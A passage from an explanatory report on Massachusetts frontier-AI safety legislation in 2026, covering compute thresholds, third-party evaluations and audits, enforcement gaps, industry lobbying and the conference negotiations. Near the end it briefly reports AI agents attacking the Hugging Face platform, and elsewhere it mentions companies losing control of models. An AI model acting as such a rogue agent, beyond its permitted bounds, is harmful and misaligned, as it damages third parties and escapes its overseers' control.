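Both drafts rely on an assumption that now looks doubtful, that the most dangerous models will be the ones that take the most computing power to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

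Under Senate Bill 37, a model below the threshold would have been exempt from the testing, shutdown and release rules, however capable it was. The redraft would cover more models because it counts later training as well as the first run. SB 53 does the same, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the redraft would cover the model. Under the original bill, the company could argue that the initial run was too small, and that the later training did not count because it started from a model that was not covered.

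This helps only when the total passes the threshold. If Anthropic's figures already include later training, those Claude models would escape the redraft too. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it trained even one model above the threshold, but its framework and transparency reports would not have to cover models below the threshold. Its safety staff would have somewhat wider protection, because the redraft's whistleblower section covers catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes.

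Lowering the computing threshold would help for a while. Senate Bill 37 would have allowed this fairly quickly, since the state's technology secretary would have updated the threshold every year by regulation. But the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed, so a model that cost less to train would still have been exempt.

Under the redraft, the attorney general would review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend updates, but would leave any change to the Legislature. The recommendations would have to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favor counting operations over measuring what a model can do, because nobody knows a model's abilities for certain until it exists. A simple alternative would cover every general-purpose model from a company above the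 revenue threshold, but then a small company with a dangerous model would not be covered.

### After the committee vote

The committee sent the redraft to Senate Ways and Means on October 16, 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. The combined bill containing Finegold's 2023 proposal had stalled there.

In January 2026 James Rooney, who heads the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, warned against "hasty overregulation" and said pending AI proposals would disrupt businesses of all sizes. He did not name any bills, and his complaint does not apply to the redraft, which would cover only companies that train frontier models.

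Moore was doubtful for a different reason. He told the State House News Service that he did not know whether any legislature had the expertise to regulate AI comprehensively. He expected lawmakers to pass narrower AI rules as parts of larger bills.

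## What did the Senate pass in 2026, who is for and against it, and where does it stand?

On July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to make the largest AI developers hire outsiders to assess how dangerous their models are, at least once every 120 days. No US state has such a rule yet. The requirement is part of an economic development bill whose House version has no rules for frontier models. Six negotiators have until January 5, 2027, to agree on one text.

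### How the rules got into the bill

The House passed its version, a $561 million borrowing package, by 148 to 2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, Representative Mark Cusack of Braintree had proposed adding a chapter on frontier AI, with independent evaluations every 180 days. The bill passed without that chapter, and the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2026), a fiscal research group, lists AI transparency among the policies found only in the Senate version.

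The bill that Senate leaders presented on July 16 included an AI chapter. Most of the chapter's text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* comes from the October 2025 redraft of Finegold's bill, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The chapter would fix one of the redraft's worst gaps by requiring a company to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. A company would also have to report losing control of a model if the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The maximum fine would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

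The July 16 text, though, called only for a study of outside checks. A nine-member commission led by the attorney general would have studied whether it was feasible for the state to require developers to hire third-party auditors, and reported by March 1, 2027.

Senator Michael Rush's amendment 471, printed as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), replaced the study commission with a requirement for risk reports, compliance audits and independent evaluations. It also moved the chapter's start from January 1, 2028, to July 1, 2027. Companies are now fighting over that requirement, which Rush added to a chapter that grew out of Finegold's bill.

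Much of Rush's wording matches Cusack's, including a plan for an "independent evaluation ecosystem". Either Rush borrowed from the House amendment or both men started from the same draft.

The Senate passed the bill just after midnight, after twelve hours of debate, according to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026). The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that by then the borrowing had grown to $575.4 million and the bill included a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law. The Legislature reprinted the amended text as Senate bill 3228, which contains the AI chapter in Section 164.

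### What the largest developers would have to do

Under Rush's amendment, a large frontier developer would publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover the developer's released frontier models and any materially more capable ones it uses internally. For each type of catastrophic risk, the developer would describe what its models can do, how that might lead to disaster, what safeguards it has added and how much risk remains. It would also compare the level of risk with that in its previous report.

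A company that says the risk is low would have to give enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". That is a demanding standard, but the company could redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In a report on biological weapons, the most persuasive evidence might be what the company has good reason to redact.

The yearly compliance audit would check whether the company had met the chapter's other main duties, including following its own safety framework. The auditor would also examine the company's internal controls and explain any serious departures from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general.

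An independent evaluator would assess the models as well as the company's conduct. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each model could help with bioweapons by giving it a short chemistry quiz. An auditor could confirm that the company gave the quiz, while an evaluator could point out that the quiz was useless and that the model might help a determined amateur. The evaluator would also review the company's latest risk report and state whether it disagreed with the conclusions.

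Each evaluation would have to cover the models' ability to automate AI research. If a model can do much of the work of designing its successor, a company's abilities may grow faster than people can check them for danger. Under the amendment, evaluators would consider how much this automation adds to catastrophic risk and to the difficulty of monitoring that risk. The July 16 text had already required developers to address the subject in their frameworks.

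Evaluators would get access to the unredacted risk reports and the company's most capable frontier models, and the company would have to reasonably answer their questions. The company could require them to work on its premises and could restrict copying or note-taking. It could also hire several evaluators, say one for biology and another for cyberattacks, as long as together they covered everything.

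The 10^26 threshold limits this access, because a company would not have to submit a capable model that fell below it.

The evaluator would publish its report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer. The report would be subject to the same redaction rules as the developer's own documents, which give the developer the power to redact. The amendment does not specify what happens if the evaluator thinks the developer has cut too much.

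Rush also made smaller changes to the whistleblower section. He added a definition of "covered employee", which the July 16 text lacked. Much like the redraft's, his definition covers only staff who handle safety risks. His changes would also let employees raise concerns internally under their own names as well as anonymously.

### One developer's calendar

The 180-day and 120-day limits do not fit together well. Suppose a company publishes a risk report on January 1, 2028, and another exactly every 180 days. It must start an evaluation within 30 days of each report and, if the 120 days run from the start of one evaluation to the start of the next, it cannot leave a longer gap than that. A company that always waited as long as possible would have this schedule:

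| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | Risk report |
| January 31 | First evaluation starts |
| May 30 | Second evaluation starts |
| June 29 | Risk report |
| July 29 | Third evaluation starts |
| November 26 | Fourth evaluation starts |
| December 26 | Risk report |

The company would have to do four evaluations a year. The 120-day limit alone would require only about three, but the evaluations that follow the two reports are 180 days apart, so the company would have to do another in each gap. It would also have a yearly compliance audit and quarterly summaries for the attorney general.

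The company could get back to three evaluations by publishing a risk report every 120 days. Three might also be enough if the limit ran from the end of one evaluation to the end of the next, but the amendment is unclear on this. Cusack's version avoided the problem by using 180 days for both.

### Who would pay, and what if a company refused?

An evaluator could have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the company. But unless the attorney general arranges other funding, the company could pay the evaluator at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the results. These rules are in some tension, because a small group that earns most of its income from one AI company has a reason to keep that company happy, even if no payment depends on a favorable report.

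Before starting, evaluators would have to disclose their funding and any recent work for the company to the attorney general. Cusack's text also barred people who worked on an evaluation from taking a job with the company for a year after the evaluation is published, but Rush's amendment has no such rule.

The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to develop a plan for increasing the supply of evaluators. The plan would include publishing qualification standards, exploring a licensing system and helping new organizations get started. If the Legislature appropriated the money, the state could pay evaluators or arrange a pooled fund. A pooled fund would best address the conflict of interest, since no company would be paying its own evaluator, but the amendment doesn't guarantee one.

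Evaluations might begin before the standards exist, and the amendment's dates conflict. The audit and evaluation requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. But the chapter that contains them does not take effect until July 1, 2027. A company could argue that it cannot qualify until the definition takes effect, which would give it until December 28, 2027, to comply.

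A worse problem is that Rush's amendment did not add skipping an evaluation to the list of violations that carry a fine. The list does cover failing to publish or send a required document, so a company that skipped its compliance audit could be fined for not publishing the auditor's report. With an evaluation, the evaluator publishes the report and the company only posts a link. The attorney general could argue that a missing link is enough for a fine, but the company's lawyers would surely disagree. The negotiators could fix this omission with one sentence. Cusack's text expressly penalized failing to conduct an evaluation and allowed injunctions to compel compliance.

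Even a $3 million fine would be at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any company these duties cover, so the rules would have to work mainly through publicity.

### Anthropic against OpenAI and Google

Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The company wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. AI safety groups also support the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

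Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and Finegold on August 18 and 19, urging Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Illinois requires one outside audit a year, which mostly checks whether a company has followed its own safety guidelines and made the disclosures the law requires. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on US state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, and compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

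The comparison is fair about the amount of work, but it leaves out who sets the standard. Carmakers don't write the rules used to inspect their brakes, whereas a compliance audit largely checks an AI company against a framework the company wrote, so a company with a weak framework can easily comply.

OpenAI also warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks lawmakers fear. The amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The reviews could only delay a release indirectly. For example, safety staff might spend weeks answering evaluators' questions, or executives might hold back a model to avoid a bad report. Those burdens are real, especially with four evaluations a year, but they are much smaller than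 having to get the state's permission.

The lack of any power to halt development also limits what supporters can promise, since a company could post a link to an alarming evaluation and keep selling the model. But the company would find it harder to keep telling the public that the risk was low. The chapter prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, and a detailed public report to the contrary would be evidence against both.

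Fowler also complains that different state rules do not make anyone safer. "It just means confusion," he said. That objection is weaker because most of the Massachusetts chapter follows California, and a company can carry out the extra evaluations without breaking another state's law. Companies sell the same model in Massachusetts and Illinois, so one evaluation could inform both states. The evaluations cost money, but confusion would come later, if several states required them on different schedules.

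OpenAI has a better case on how often evaluations should happen, because a company might have to pay for a new one when its models had barely changed since the last. Supporters can answer that companies may use much stronger models internally long before releasing them, and that a yearly check could miss this. An evaluation every 180 days, timed to follow each risk report, would be an obvious compromise.

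The argument became more pointed after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PYMNTS cites the attack as one reason for growing concern about rogue agents. Under the Senate text, a company might have to report a similar incident even if nobody was injured, provided it involved a loss of control that materially raised catastrophic risk.

Governor Healey did not include the AI safeguards in her original economic development proposal, Ryan reports, and she is trying to attract AI companies and keep startup founders from leaving. The revenue test means the evaluations should not worry many founders, but it would also exempt a lab that raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. Cusack's version would also have covered companies that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

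### Other states and Congress

According to the American Enterprise Institute, the California, New York and Illinois laws all cover safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. Illinois goes further than California by requiring the yearly outside audit. Massachusetts would require a similar audit and add the evaluations. Because the Massachusetts chapter copies so much from California's law, its effectiveness would also depend partly on how well California's version works in practice. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

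Congress could override state AI laws, including any that Massachusetts enacts. The US Senate rejected a limit on such laws by 99 to 1 in 2025, but President Donald Trump urged Congress that November to try again and suggested using the annual defense bill, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

On July 23, 2026, while the Massachusetts Senate was debating its own bill, members of the US House introduced one that would require transparency and third-party audits from frontier developers. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the sponsors had narrowed the part that overrides state laws after critics called it too broad. The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency, a power nobody would have under the Massachusetts chapter.

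A federal law like this might cancel the Massachusetts evaluations, depending on how the override is worded and whether a court treats a federal audit and a state evaluation as the same subject. Passing the state bill first would not protect it, since Congress can override existing state laws.

Under the Senate text, a company could satisfy the incident reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal standard that the attorney general had approved. The text offers no similar option for evaluations.

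### In conference

Both chambers named negotiators on July 30. The Senate negotiators are Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant. The House negotiators are Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Rodrigues and Michlewitz chair their chambers' Ways and Means committees.

As one of the negotiators, Finegold can defend the AI chapter, but it is one of several Senate proposals that the House could reject. The two chambers' borrowing totals are only about $14 million apart, so the hardest disagreements are probably over policy. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's list of Senate-only items also includes the tax rebate change, a right to build duplexes, and municipal control of liquor licenses. House negotiators could accept some of these and ask the Senate to give up the AI rules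 in return.

If the chapter survives the negotiations, it has a good chance of passing. Members can only accept or reject the whole text, and few representatives would reject more than half a billion dollars in borrowing to get rid of one chapter on AI. But senators could not restore the chapter if the negotiators dropped it.

In mid-November, House Majority Leader Michael Moran told Lisinski that he did not expect the Legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiations. By December 3, 12 remained, including the economic development bill. Mendelsohn writes that Michlewitz said lawmakers might not finish them all, while Rodrigues was optimistic. If lawmakers do not finish the economic development bill by January 5, its AI rules will expire with it.
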